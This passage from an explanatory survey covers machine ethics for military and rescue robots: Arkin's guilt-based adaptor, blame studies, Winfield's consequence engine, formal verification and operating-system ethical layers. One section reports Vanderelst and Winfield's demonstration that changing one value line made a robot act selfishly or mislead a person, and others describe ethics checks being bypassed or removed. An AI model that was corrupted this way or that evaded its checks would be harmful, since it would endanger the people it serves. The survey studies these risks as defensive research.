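They found serious faults both in giving robots explicit moral principles and in having them develop morality through learning or evolution. A robot that must prevent harm would need detailed information about medicine and human intentions to recognise that a medic holding a knife over a wounded fighter is trying to help. A robot that must maximise good consequences may not finish calculating in time to act. Learning avoids the need to write every rule, but it works best with one clear goal, and soldiers have several.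 Breeding programs by "survival of the most moral" is circular, because someone has to define "most moral" before the selection can start.

Lin and colleagues therefore recommended a hybrid of fixed rules and learning. They thought virtue ethics, which concerns good character more than correct acts, suited this hybrid best. They rejected a proposal to make machines generally altruistic, since a military robot has to be fierce towards enemies and helpful to allies. But they considered a virtuous robot a distant prospect, so for the time being they would program in the laws of war and rules of engagement as a proxy for full morality, which is close to what Arkin was already doing.

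They also noticed that learned patterns come with no explanation of why the machine chose an action. They suggested that top-down virtues could be used to evaluate the learned behaviour and explain it rationally. Like any after-the-fact explanation, this would need to be tested against what the network computes.

Colin Allen, a philosopher whose work Lin and colleagues drew on, also described moral agency as a hybrid of two processes in *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010). He thought the two often run at different speeds. People can ask a few questions before they shoot, but must return to the rest afterwards, hoping to do better next time.

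Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, combined rules and learning differently. In *Towards Moral Machines*, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) date their research programme to the turn of the century. In their method, ethicists judge a set of cases, and a computer searches for a principle that reproduces their verdicts. The principle then goes into a working system "to determine and defend ethically preferable actions" (Machine Ethics, the project's website).

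The cases in their medical program concerned patients who refuse treatment. In Nallur's example, a patient turns down an antibiotic that could save their life. The program classified the refusal as less than fully autonomous, because the patient might not foresee the consequences, and recommended that the nurse try again to change the patient's mind.

Nobody needs to be a programmer to follow the method. Imagine that a panel of military lawyers compares waiting with firing at once. For each case, somebody scores how much better (+) or worse (−) waiting would be for civilians and for the army's own troops:

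| Case | Civilians | Own troops | Panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | Wait |
| 2 | +1 | −2 | Fire |
| 3 | +3 | −2 | Wait |

A principle that fits all three verdicts is:

```
WAIT IF   civilians ≥ 1  AND  troops ≥ 0
OR IF     civilians ≥ 3  AND  troops ≥ −2
OTHERWISE FIRE
```

A fourth case has scores of +2 and −1. Neither line of the principle applies, so the machine fires, though the panel never considered anything like it. An inspector can find this gap by reading the principle and take the case back to the lawyers. A neural network trained on the same verdicts would also have the gap, but nobody could find it by reading the network.

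This approach is the best compromise of the period for anyone who wants a system they can inspect, because it derives a rule from human judgements. It still depends on the people who assign the scores and choose the panel. The lawyers may also agree on a case for different reasons, and two principles that fit all the past verdicts can lead to different verdicts in the next case.

### The ethical adaptor

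Arkin's group drew on psychology by adding guilt to the weapon design that contained the governor. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin complained that machine ethics had largely ignored the moral emotions. The governor acts before a shot, while the ethical adaptor acts afterwards, taking weapons away for the rest of the mission if a strike has done more harm than the robot predicted. "Guilt" here is only the name of a number, and Arkin and colleagues said plainly that the robot feels nothing.

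The formula comes from two psychologists, Smits and De Boeck, who modelled how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation. Arkin's group kept its shape but used it to calculate an amount of guilt instead of a probability. After each strike, the robot estimates the actual damage from its sensors and from reports by troops on the ground, and compares this with its forecast. If the damage exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, the program adds guilt:

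```
new guilt = old guilt + a × (power − threshold)

power =  ∞ × friendly casualties
      +  1 × civilian casualties
      + 50 × excess civilian casualties
      + 25 × excess damage to civilian buildings
      +      criticism from the operator
```

"Excess" means harm beyond what the target's military necessity allows. In the example, the program counts it in steps, such as from "none" to "low". The factor *a* is 1 for a mission of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. The group chose all these values arbitrarily, to show that the idea works.

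In the simulated test, a robotic helicopter patrols two kill zones on a mission of medium importance. It drops a guided bomb on an enemy unit, having predicted no harm to civilians or buildings. Ground troops then report two dead civilians, and the robot observes that a building is badly damaged. With no friendly casualties, no criticism and a threshold of zero, the sum is:

```
0.75 × (2 × 1  +  1 × 50  +  1 × 25)  =  57.75
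```

Each class of weapon has its own guilt limit, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest. The total of 57.75 is over the limit for bombs, so the helicopter can no longer use them and attacks the next target with a Hellfire missile. That strike also kills more civilians than predicted. Guilt reaches the maximum of 100, and the program switches off every weapon. The helicopter can go on scouting, but it can't fire again until someone reviews the mission or an operator overrides the adaptor and takes responsibility for the override. Guilt never falls during a mission unless an operator intervenes.

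The weights make the number mainly a measure of how far casualties exceeded the governor's forecast. Each dead civilian adds one point before scaling, while one step of excess casualties adds 50. If the governor had predicted 20 civilian deaths, found them acceptable and been right, the adaptor would have added nothing. Few people would feel guilt in that pattern, but it makes good sense as a check on bad forecasts, because the governor's entire proportionality test depends on the forecast.

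The adaptor doesn't identify the cause of a bad forecast. If the map was missing a row of houses, a smaller weapon will still hit them. Because *a* shrinks as the mission becomes more important, the same two deaths and ruined building would add only 38.5 points on a high-priority mission. This can loosen the limits a second time, since the governor has already allowed more harm for an important target.

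When there are no friendly casualties, the formula multiplies zero by their infinite weight. The result is undefined, and the arithmetic that most computers use represents it as a special value called "not a number". Any test of whether that value exceeds a limit is false, so a program that copied the formula literally would take no weapons away after a strike that killed civilians but no friendly troops. The prototype evidently treated the product as zero.

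These faults are easy to find because the adaptor is a short sum that an investigator can redo by hand, even though it came from psychology. But the psychological model supplied only the form of the equation, and nothing in the model justifies using 50 rather than 5 or 500.

Arkin and colleagues left out compassion, partly because few computational models of it existed. They argued that a robot that strictly obeyed the laws of war would in effect be compassionate, since those laws already protect civilians and the wounded. That may be true of the protections the law spells out, but it doesn't cover the soldier who could lawfully shoot and decides not to.

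### How people judge a strike by a machine

In 2014 the US Office of Naval Research announced $7.5 million in grants over five years for university research on the ethics of autonomous robots, according to Wikipedia's *Machine ethics*. Under the programme, Bringsjord was on the same team as Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts. In *Right from Wrong* (Stacey, 2014), Malle said that even partly autonomous robots would soon face moral choices, such as whether to follow the voice of a child or an older adult coming from earthquake rubble. He argued that they would need at least some "moral competence".

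Malle and Scheutz wanted to know what people expect of such machines. In *AI in the Sky*, part of a project funded by a Navy grant, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz borrowed a plot from the film *Eye in the Sky*. Terrorists are preparing a suicide bombing, and commanders have approved a missile strike on them. Then a child enters the blast zone. Depending on the version, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI makes the final decision to launch the missile or cancel the strike.

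The first study recruited 720 people online. The researchers excluded those whose comments showed that they didn't accept a machine as a moral decision-maker, which was 29 percent of those who read about the AI and 51 percent of those who read about the drone. About 500 people remained. Few of them condemned either choice, but the pattern differed between people and machines:

| Share calling the decision morally wrong | Cancelled | Launched |
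|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 26% | 15% |
| Drone or AI | 20% | 28% |

Blame, rated from 0 to 100, followed the same pattern. People blamed the pilot more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed the machines roughly equally for either. The effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it recurred in a second study of 549 people that compared the pilot with the AI.

Malle and colleagues concluded that people hold humans and machines to the same norms but accept different excuses from them. In the second study and a third, with 556 people, they asked beforehand what the pilot, drone or AI should do. Between 80 and 83 percent favoured launching, regardless of which was deciding. A pilot who launches is carrying out an approved plan, and one who cancels is going against it, but people may think of a machine as outside the chain of command.

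The third study gave this explanation some support. When the story called the drone "autonomous" only once, the difference between drone and pilot was no longer statistically significant. An ordinary pilot received over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, but only 8.5 points more if the commanders had given him full authority to decide. That reduction narrowly missed statistical significance, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

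*May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reviewed the research on such decisions and again concluded that people impose the same norms on humans and robots. However, an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, on whether to sacrifice one person to save several, had found that people applied different norms to each.

A designer who wants a robot to match human judgement would have to choose between following people's recommendations and avoiding their blame. Four people in five said that the machine should launch, but they blamed it about equally for launching and cancelling. A robot built to follow their recommendations would therefore launch, while one built to avoid blame would have little reason to prefer either option. A pilot trying to avoid blame would launch. The people who favoured launching were ordinary internet users reading a short story, so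 their agreement doesn't show that the strike would be proportionate.

The story also allowed only two choices, whereas in the film people on the ground try to get the girl out of the way before the missile comes. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, objects to treating the ethics of lethal technology as a trolley problem, in which someone has already fixed the options and the only task left is to justify harm. A robot trained on answers to such puzzles could become good at choosing whom to kill without learning to look for ways to avoid killing.

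The people whom Malle's group excluded also matter. In nine studies, reported in *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray found that people disliked having machines make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. The dislike persisted even when the outcome was good. If public judgement sets the standard, engineers should perhaps not give machines these decisions at all. Bigman and Gray also looked at ways to make machines more acceptable, such as limiting them to giving advice.

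### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

The American philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser thought neither approach would produce a machine fit to decide whom to kill. They made two objections in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). The first is that human moral judgement can't be reduced to rules, so a program, which can only follow rules, can't replicate it. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains that this objection assumes an autonomous weapon must be able to replicate that judgement.

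Some philosophers, known as particularists, believe that morality has no general principles. Purves and colleagues' argument didn't depend on this view. They pointed out that even the main defenders of moral principles say that applying them takes judgement. John Stuart Mill thought that hardly any kind of action was always right or always wrong. W. D. Ross listed general duties but held that deciding which one matters most in a given situation takes careful consideration. Similarly, a commander who knows that harm must not be "excessive" still has to judge whether a particular harm is excessive.

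Arkin largely conceded the general point but denied that it mattered for his robots. He told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that it was impossible for now to capture all of human morality, or even all the laws of war. His group wanted to use such robots only in narrow circumstances, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, and to encode only the rules that apply there. This works as long as the circumstances stay narrow, but the building may turn out to contain a family, and a robot with a short list of rules can't be relied on to recognise that it has left the situation its designers planned for.

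Others reply, as Arkin does, that the standard is too high. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* requires only that a machine perform better than the average human soldier. A finite list of rules could meet this lower standard and still get some cases wrong. Purves and colleagues could answer that machines and soldiers make different kinds of mistakes. A machine may be better at facts and at carrying out a plan, but worse at recognising what matters morally. Whether its advantages outweigh that weakness depends on the mission.

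The argument also fails to show that no program could judge well, even if Purves and colleagues are right that morality can't be captured in a finite list of rules. A neural network is a finite program, but it doesn't contain a list of moral rules. If it can learn to recognise a face without a definition of that face, it may learn to recognise excessive harm without a definition of "excessive".

But anyone who denies that moral judgement can be reduced to rules has to accept that a machine with good moral judgement would be at least partly inscrutable, because a complete and intelligible account of how its network judges would be such a set of rules. Someone who also insists on transparent weapons should conclude, as many critics do, that no machine should make decisions that call for such judgement. Logicists can hope for a machine that is both readable and good at moral judgement, but only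 if they can find the rules.

### Acting for the right reasons

The second objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Purves and colleagues imagined a racist soldier who goes to war to kill members of a certain group, but who obeys the rules and kills only lawful targets. They also imagined a sociopath who follows orders just as correctly but is unmoved by moral reasons. Most people would find it wrong to send either man to fight if better soldiers were available. Purves and colleagues concluded that killing should be done for the right reasons, and argued that a machine can't act for reasons at all.

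They called this a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but one that other reasons could outweigh, for example if the machines behaved much better than soldiers. They gave no figure for how much better.

The comparison with the two soldiers is open to doubt. People may object to the racist because they expect him to commit murder as soon as nobody is watching, whereas a machine has no hatred to act on. The story stipulates that he won't, but people sometimes still react to a risk they have been told to ignore. The sociopath is a closer match to the machine, since he also lacks moral feeling. But if an army could prove that he would always act lawfully and kill fewer civilians than anyone else, it might have a duty to those civilians to send him.

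The relevant reasons could also be those of the person who uses the weapon. A bullet has no reasons, and people judge a shooting by the motives of whoever fired. On this view, a commander who sends a drone to stop a massacre acts for a good reason, and the drone is only the means. Purves and colleagues would answer that a bullet doesn't choose its victim. They accepted the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from children would face a moral objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They added that such a mine could still be better overall, because it would spare the children.

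The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies on engineering grounds that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so a useful one must be able to interpret and respond to human blame. A robot that changed its conduct when people explained what it had done wrong would be responding to moral criticism, at least outwardly. The adaptor does this very crudely, by raising its guilt value when the operator criticises it. Purves and colleagues could object that changing one's behaviour differs from grasping why the criticism is fair, and no test of behaviour could settle that disagreement.

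Purves and Jenkins later returned to the subject with Michael Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They acknowledged that critics had found it hard to explain why it should matter to a combatant whether a machine or a person kills him. They also asked whether the usual worries apply equally to long-range weapons under human control.

If reasons matter and machines have none, a decision trace can't show the most important thing, whether anyone had a good reason for an attack. To find out, an inspector would have to question the officer who rated the target's importance and read whatever that officer wrote down at the time.

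## Simulated consequences and formal proof, 2014–2019

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, built an ethical check that simulates the consequences of each action a robot could take and steers it away from those that would end badly for people. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, joined him in trying to prove that such a check always chooses the right option. None of their robots carried weapons. Arkin's ethical governor mainly blocks or adjusts attacks that another program proposes, and his group tested it on a handful of scenarios. The Bristol and Liverpool robots, by contrast, could start a protective action themselves, and some of their decision programs came with proofs that covered untested cases.

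### Looking ten seconds ahead

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, called their program a consequence engine. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and repeats this loop:

```
Every half second:
    Read where everyone is and which way they are heading
    For each possible action:
        Simulate the next 10 seconds
        Score the danger to the robot and to each person
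    Weight the actions by their scores
    Let the controller choose among them
```

The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds of events, enough to try about 30 actions.

To explain the scoring, Winfield and colleagues described a person walking towards a hole in the ground. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means falling into the hole. The robot has four options:

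| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The rule for choosing is short:

```
IF    the person is equally safe whatever the robot does
THEN  allow the actions that are safe for the robot
ELSE  allow the actions that are least dangerous for the person
```

The person's scores differ, so the rule allows only "ahead and right", and the robot bumps into the person before they reach the hole. A robot forbidden from all collisions would not have intervened.

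The rule as written has a gap. Suppose the person is standing still, far from the hole, and only "ahead and right" would hit them. The actions again score differently for the person, so the rule allows every action that misses them, even the one that drives the robot into the hole. The rule was only a sketch, and the working robot added up weighted scores instead. A later version for formal checking closed the gap by first selecting the best actions for people and then choosing the best of those for the robot.

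### One person, then two

Winfield and colleagues used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, for the trials. One ran the consequence engine. The others stood in for people and drove towards a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square, that they couldn't detect. They swerved to avoid collisions, so the first robot could divert them by getting in their way.

With one "person", the rescuer succeeded in every run, though the paper doesn't give the number of runs. With two, both heading for the hole from the same distance, the researchers did 33 runs. The rescuer saved both in 9 percent of them and at least one in 58 percent, which works out to three runs with both saved, 16 with only one saved and 14 with neither.

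In some of the failures, the robot turned towards one "person", then the other, and reached neither in time. The engine started afresh every half second with no memory of its last choice, so the robot could abandon a rescue it had begun. Most of the successes came from luck, because small differences in starting time and position made one "person" appear to be in danger first, and the robot went to that one.

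A rule for breaking ties would probably have saved more of them, since the robot never failed when it had only one to save. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out such a rule because they thought it should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a fair point about whom to save, but even a coin toss would give both people an equal chance, which is better for them than a robot that can't choose between them.

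The same problem could arise in a weapon. A missile flying towards a truck could use a consequence engine to turn away from a bus that drives into its path, whereas a check that runs only before launch couldn't respond to the bus. If there were buses on both sides, the missile might swing between two bad courses until it hit something.

Prediction was easy in this experiment because overhead cameras tracked every robot, a laptop ran the simulation, and the programmers had already put the hole on the map. The engine assumed that each "person" would continue in a straight line, which was nearly true. In *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, Winfield (2014) called the result a "minimally ethical robot" and didn't claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in any formal sense.

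### Checking every case

Success in every trial doesn't guarantee success in the next one, which was also Bringsjord's reason for preferring proof. Dennis and Fisher's approach was to prove things about the part of the machine that makes the decision. They wrote that part as a rational agent, a program made up of beliefs about the world, goals, and plans for reaching the goals. For a missile, it might contain:

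```
Belief   people near the impact point
Belief   empty field within reach
Goal     destroy the launcher
Plan     IF people near the impact point
         AND empty field within reach
         THEN turn towards the field
```

A model checker is a program that tests such an agent exhaustively. It runs the agent with one set of beliefs, goes back to the last point where a belief could have been different, and continues from there with the alternative. It stops when it has covered every combination or found one that breaks the stated property. The undecidability theorem about judging arbitrary software does not rule out this check, because the agent is small and has a limited number of possible inputs.

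Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, applied the method to the controlling agent of an unmanned aircraft. Dennis and Fisher describe the system, called Ethan, as assuming that normal flight is ethical and reasoning about ethics only in an emergency. A planning program then proposes several courses of action and labels each with the principles it would break, such as "do not collide with people" or the Rules of the Air. The agent ranks the plans by the seriousness of the violations. The model checker confirmed that the agent chooses a plan that breaks a principle only if all the others are worse.

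The planner in a system like this could be a neural network that nobody can interpret, since the proof concerns only the agent that chooses between its plans. But the agent depends on the planner's labels, so if the planner fails to mark a plan as dangerous to people, the agent may choose it even though the proof is correct.

### One property, step by step

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the consequence engine so that a model checker could examine it. They gave the engine four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision, and the robot in a collision. Each of the 16 pairs of action and outcome could be true or false, which gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations.

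One of the properties they proved was that the engine never lets a person fall if it has an action that it predicts would prevent this. In logic, with □ for "always", B for "the engine believes" and ∧ for "and", it looks like this:

```
□ ( B selected(a1) ∧ B outcome(a1, person in hole)
      →  B outcome(a2, person in hole)
       ∧ B outcome(a3, person in hole)
       ∧ B outcome(a4, person in hole) )
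```

If the engine selects action 1 and predicts that it will end with a person in the hole, it must also predict that outcome for actions 2, 3 and 4.

This holds because, in the earlier example, an action that leaves a person in the hole scores at least 10 for people, while any other action scores at most 4, for a collision. The engine keeps only the actions with the lowest score for people, so it can keep one that leaves a person in the hole only if all four actions do.

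Suppose a programmer types 1 instead of 10 for the hole. Action 1 drops a person into the hole and scores 1, while action 2 bumps into them and scores 4, so the engine selects action 1. The checker would find this combination and print it as a counterexample, even if nobody had thought to test it.

This kind of check could have helped Arkin's group. If they had used a model checker to try to prove that the governor never endangers civilians with one weapon when another would spare them, it should have returned a counterexample like the bomb and the taxi. They would then have had to change the search or defend it.

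### True beliefs and false ones

Like Bringsjord's proofs, these show what the engine chooses given its beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are true. In slides for a 2015 workshop, Fisher wrote that verifying the agent shows what the system tries to do and why, but not what it does.

Dennis and colleagues ran into this limit when they tried to verify the robot together with its surroundings. They built a simulated world of 25 squares, with a hole in the middle and two people who might each step towards it at any moment. They proved that the robot always reached its destination, but couldn't prove that nobody fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger.

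Dennis and colleagues did prove a weaker guarantee for each person: if the robot believes that this person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, the person never falls into the hole. They had not necessarily expected this to hold for both people, since the robot can't be in two places at once. It held because, in this layout, the robot always began by moving to a particular corner, and whenever both people were in danger, the hole blocked its path to the second one. The guarantee therefore didn't apply to that person, who fell in with a probability of about 72 percent, while the first person never did.

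Someone reading only the proved statement might think that both people were well protected. An inspector of a weapon would need to check how often the "if" condition of each guarantee holds, as well as whether the guarantee has been proved.

The engine also evaluated only one action at a time, so it couldn't detect when a harmless action would leave only harmful ones later. For example, a missile might fly past the last empty field and then have nowhere safe to come down.

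### A robot that keeps a readable record

The early engines reduced each option to a single number, which made their choices hard to explain and verify. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Winfield and Vanderelst deliberately relied on internal simulation instead of verifying logical statements. The Bristol and Liverpool researchers then combined the two approaches. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues kept the simulator but used explicit rules to compare its predictions.

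Their ethical layer has four parts. A simulator predicts the result of each option. A decision module, written as a rational agent, compares the results. If every option leaves a person too close to danger, a planner generates new ones, such as points where the robot could move into the person's path. An "ethical black box" records the process.

Bremner and colleagues used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a test code because they are simple and well known. The robot must keep people from harm, then obey orders, then protect itself. They tried the design on two NAO robots, which are small humanoids, with one playing the human. In one demonstration, the "human" walked towards a dangerous object, A, while the robot was on its way to a safe one, B. The planner added three interception points, and the robot compared five options:

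| Option | Keeps the human far enough from danger? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A | No | Rejected |
| Go to B | No | Rejected |
| Interception point 1 | Yes | Chosen, because the robot stays further from danger than at point 2 |
| Interception point 2 | Yes | Rejected |
| Interception point 3 | No | Rejected |

The robot intercepted the "human", who stopped, and then walked on to B. In other demonstrations, the robot walked towards danger when ordered to, but delayed obeying an order while the "human" needed help. Bremner and colleagues reported one representative trial of each of the five demonstrations.

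The black box stores timestamped records of everyone's position, the options, the predictions for each option, the agent's beliefs and the rule that settled the choice. An investigator can therefore find out why the robot went to point 1 without trusting an explanation made up afterwards, and can compare the prediction with what happened. In this trial, the robot's predicted walking times were wrong and it met the "human" from the side, but it corrected its course on the way. The log can't show whether the tracking cameras were accurate, or whether a real person would have walked in a straight line and stopped.

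Some of the agent's ethics are not in its rules but in thresholds that determine when a distance from danger is good enough. In the demonstration above, the threshold was 1.5 metres. In another, Bremner and colleagues reduced it to 1 metre and added a preference for arriving early, and the robot intercepted the "human" much closer to the dangerous object. The threshold is easy to find and read, but someone has to notice that it is ethically important.

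The model checker proved that the decision module followed all three laws. With two options to compare, each proof took less than a minute on a desktop computer and covered 1,192 states of the program. With three options, the group gave up after a week. The checker was also trying impossible inputs, such as A being safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. After the group ruled these out, each proof took about three days and covered 1.7 million states.

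The checker's result covered three options, but the robot in the rescue compared five. A short argument by hand extends the result to five, because the program chooses an option only if it beats each of the others in turn, but the checker didn't establish this. The checker also examined an automatic translation of the decision module, not the Python code running on the robot. The program can't choose between two options that tie on every measure, so the group assumed that such ties would never happen.

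A lethal weapon would need a different code, since it couldn't follow one that forbids ever harming a human. The strict ranking is a harder problem. If civilian safety always comes first, the program will hold fire whenever an attack would put a civilian at more risk than the threshold allows, however important the target. Below the threshold, it treats all risks to civilians as equal, whereas proportionality requires weighing harm against military advantage. Dennis and colleagues had noted a similar weakness in their 2015 version, which couldn't let a disaster for the robot outweigh a minor problem for a person. A designer could vary the threshold with the target's importance, but that would bring back Arkin's table and the question of who fills it in.

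### Turning an ethical robot into a harmful one

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) tested how hard it would be to corrupt a robot of this kind. One NAO robot played a person choosing between two buttons, one of which brought a reward. The other robot, acting as an ethical assistant, had information about which button was correct. It predicted where the "person" was heading and pointed out the correct button if they were about to choose the wrong one.

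The researchers then changed the one line of the program that rates how desirable an outcome is. One change made the robot take the reward for itself, and another made it direct the "person" to the wrong button, though it gained nothing by this. The predictions worked as before. A robot that can work out what will help someone can also work out what will hurt them, so changing its values is enough to make it harmful.

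The demonstration used a toy game, and Vanderelst and Winfield called the result hardly surprising. It matters because it shows how little a saboteur would need to do. They described three ways this could happen. A dishonest manufacturer could build in bad behaviour, a user or engineer could choose bad settings, or a hacker could change the rules. They considered hacking the most serious because one attack could affect a whole fleet of driverless cars.

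Winfield's opinion changed as the work went on. In the preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) still advocated ethical robots, provided laws and institutions governed their use. In a blog post from that period, Winfield wrote that the benefits far outweighed the risks and proposed that robots confirm their rules with a secure server. By 2018, both researchers seriously doubted the wisdom of putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all. Winfield announced the change in Robohub's *why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*.

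Their case is weaker for weapons than for cars. They argued that a car with explicit ethics is easier to turn into a weapon than a car without them. But an armed drone is already a weapon, and one with no ethical check is even easier for a hacker to misuse. If someone removes the rules from a governor that can only block shots, the army is left with roughly the drone it would have had without the governor. The danger is greater with a program that predicts where civilians will go and chooses its own actions, because a corrupted version could use those predictions against those civilians. That is a reason to let a weapon's ethical layer hold fire, turn away or give a warning, but never start an attack.

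Vanderelst and Winfield's best protection against bad settings was to give users no settings to change. An army can't fully adopt this, because its rules of engagement differ between missions. It could instead protect the rules that come from the laws of war, as Arkin's two-key system was meant to do, and let commanders add restrictions but not remove them.

In the 2016 version of the server proposal, a robot that can't authenticate its rules stops working, while in the 2018 version it carries on without its ethical functions. Carrying on may be sensible for a car on a motorway, but a weapon that fails the check should lose its ability to fire. Since an enemy can jam radio links, the check would also have to work without a server or take place before launch. Later researchers tried to protect the rules with hardware.

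Formal proof can help catch a bad edit. A proof applies only to the version the checker examined, so changing even one number requires a new proof. Checking two options takes under a minute, so an army could run the check before each mission, but people would be tempted to skip a check that took three days. The check would catch a changed score, like the 1 typed in place of 10, as long as nobody had also changed the property it tests. These safeguards protect civilians against hackers and careless programmers, but an army that controls the rules, the property and the server could still loosen its own rules.

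## Ethical checks in the operating system and the hardware, 2015–2021

An ethical check can apply its rules correctly and still fail because of where it sits in the machine. Suppose engineers add a checking program to a drone that already flies and shoots. Another program may bypass the checker and send the fire command straight to the weapon. A technician may delete the checker, and the drone will still fly and shoot. Or the perception software may report a truck but not the hospital beside it, so no rule seems to apply.

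Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), at Rensselaer, argued in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* that ethical control belongs in the operating system, the basic software through which a robot's other programs reach its sensors and motors. A check there is harder to bypass or delete, but it can still receive bad information.

### Two futures

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord began with a story set in 2084. A healthcare company's robots have lost their expensive logic-based controls, and the company buys an "empathy" module for those that care for the dying. One robot looks after a man with leukaemia whose six-year-old daughter will probably end up on the streets. It comes across a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. The robot decides to do the same for the girl. In a second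 story, terrorists steal a NATO robot with superb ethical controls and discard the controls, which they can do because these sit above the operating system.

Both stories are set in a future where the operating system has only shallow safeguards, such as a ban on firing a loaded gun aimed directly at someone. At best, engineers check each added program separately. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord said their group's 2006 paper took this approach. In the future they wanted, every operating system contains an "ethical substrate", a layer between the higher-level programs and the sensors and motors. Every action needs its approval, including actions proposed by programs whose makers never thought about ethics. Ideally, every installation, removal and update needs its approval too.

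To make this possible, each program comes with a description of what it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden, and of what it knows and can do. The program itself may be a neural network, or may even work by throwing darts at a wall. The substrate combines all the descriptions with the robot's own rules and knowledge, and a theorem prover looks for a contradiction. A simplified version of the drug story looks like this:

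```
Empathy program       The robot ought to take care of the patient's needs
Information program   The patient needs money
                      The robot has no legal way to get any
Robot's knowledge     Taking care of that need means giving money
                      Giving money requires having money
                      Having money requires selling drugs
                        or some legal activity
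                      Selling drugs is illegal
Robot's rules         Illegal acts are forbidden
```

Each added program passes when checked alone. Together with the robot's knowledge, however, the programs make a forbidden act obligatory. SNARK, an existing theorem prover, found the contradiction.

The prover can't determine which statement to remove. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggested rejecting the new program or making the fewest changes that restore consistency. But deleting the ban on illegal acts and deleting the duty to the patient each count as one change, so a repair program that only counts changes might delete the ban. A weapon would need some rules that the repair program could not change.

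Searching for contradictions is also a weaker check than requiring a proof that an action is permitted, as the Rensselaer group had done earlier. If nobody had told the robot that selling drugs was illegal, the prover would have found no contradiction. And if a neural network's maker describes it inaccurately, the proof applies to the description rather than the network.

The group's own robots didn't meet the new requirement. Their ethics software ran only when the robot classed a situation as ethically charged, so any case the robot failed to flag never reached it. A fast, shallow layer processed the situation first, then a layer that compared it with past cases, and then the slower logics. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledged the shortfall and explained that they had no access to the operating systems of medical or military robots. They compared controls above the operating system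 to the speed limiters in cars, which owners can disable by following instructions on the internet.

*Programming systems* (De Mol and Primiero, 2018) describes a project that linked ethical reasoning to proofs about the operating system and showed that this was feasible in a self-driving system. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021), the operating system is the next step after choosing an ethical theory and automating its proofs. According to the paper, only a check at this level guarantees that the ethical code stays in force.

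That claim is too strong, because an operating system is software too, and the terrorists could install a different one. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, a set of lecture slides by Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), describes the robot's base layer as something that nobody can remove or modify. The logic does not enforce this, so engineers have to ensure it.

### A logic of knowledge and intention

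The drug example uses standard deontic logic, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose only because it is easy to explain. For serious use they had the deontic cognitive event calculus. Its core is the event calculus, a way of writing down how events start and end states of the world. For example, a missile's impact at time 3 might start the state "launcher destroyed". The larger calculus adds statements about what agents know, believe, intend and ought to do:

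```
K(a, t, p)       agent a knows at time t that p
B(a, t, p)       a believes at time t that p
I(a, t, p)       a intends at time t that p
O(a, t, s, p)    in situation s, a ought at time t to see to p
```

The duty operator depends on a situation, which blocks contradictions like the one about the patrol that has harmed civilians.

Ordinary logic allows a program to swap two names for the same thing anywhere, which can cause errors in statements about knowledge. Suppose a drone knows that the launcher's owner is a lawful target, and the owner is a man called Moe. The program could then conclude that the drone knows Moe is a lawful target, even though the drone may not know who owns the launcher. If the program also records that the drone doesn't know Moe is a lawful target, it has a contradiction, although every statement it started with was true.

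The group's prover, ShadowProver, avoids this mistake by replacing each statement about knowledge, belief or duty with a single symbol. It then passes the result to an ordinary prover, which can't swap names inside the original statement. If the ordinary prover finds no proof, ShadowProver applies its own rules about knowledge and duty and tries again.

### Automating double effect

The doctrine of double effect is an old principle about when a person may do something that has both good and bad effects. It underlies much thinking about self-defence and just war. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord turned it into conditions that a program can test. In the outline below, Γ is everything the program has been told, ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ means "does not prove":

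| Condition in plain words | Outline |
|---|---|
| 1. No rule forbids the action | Γ ⊬ O(a, t, s, not doing it) |
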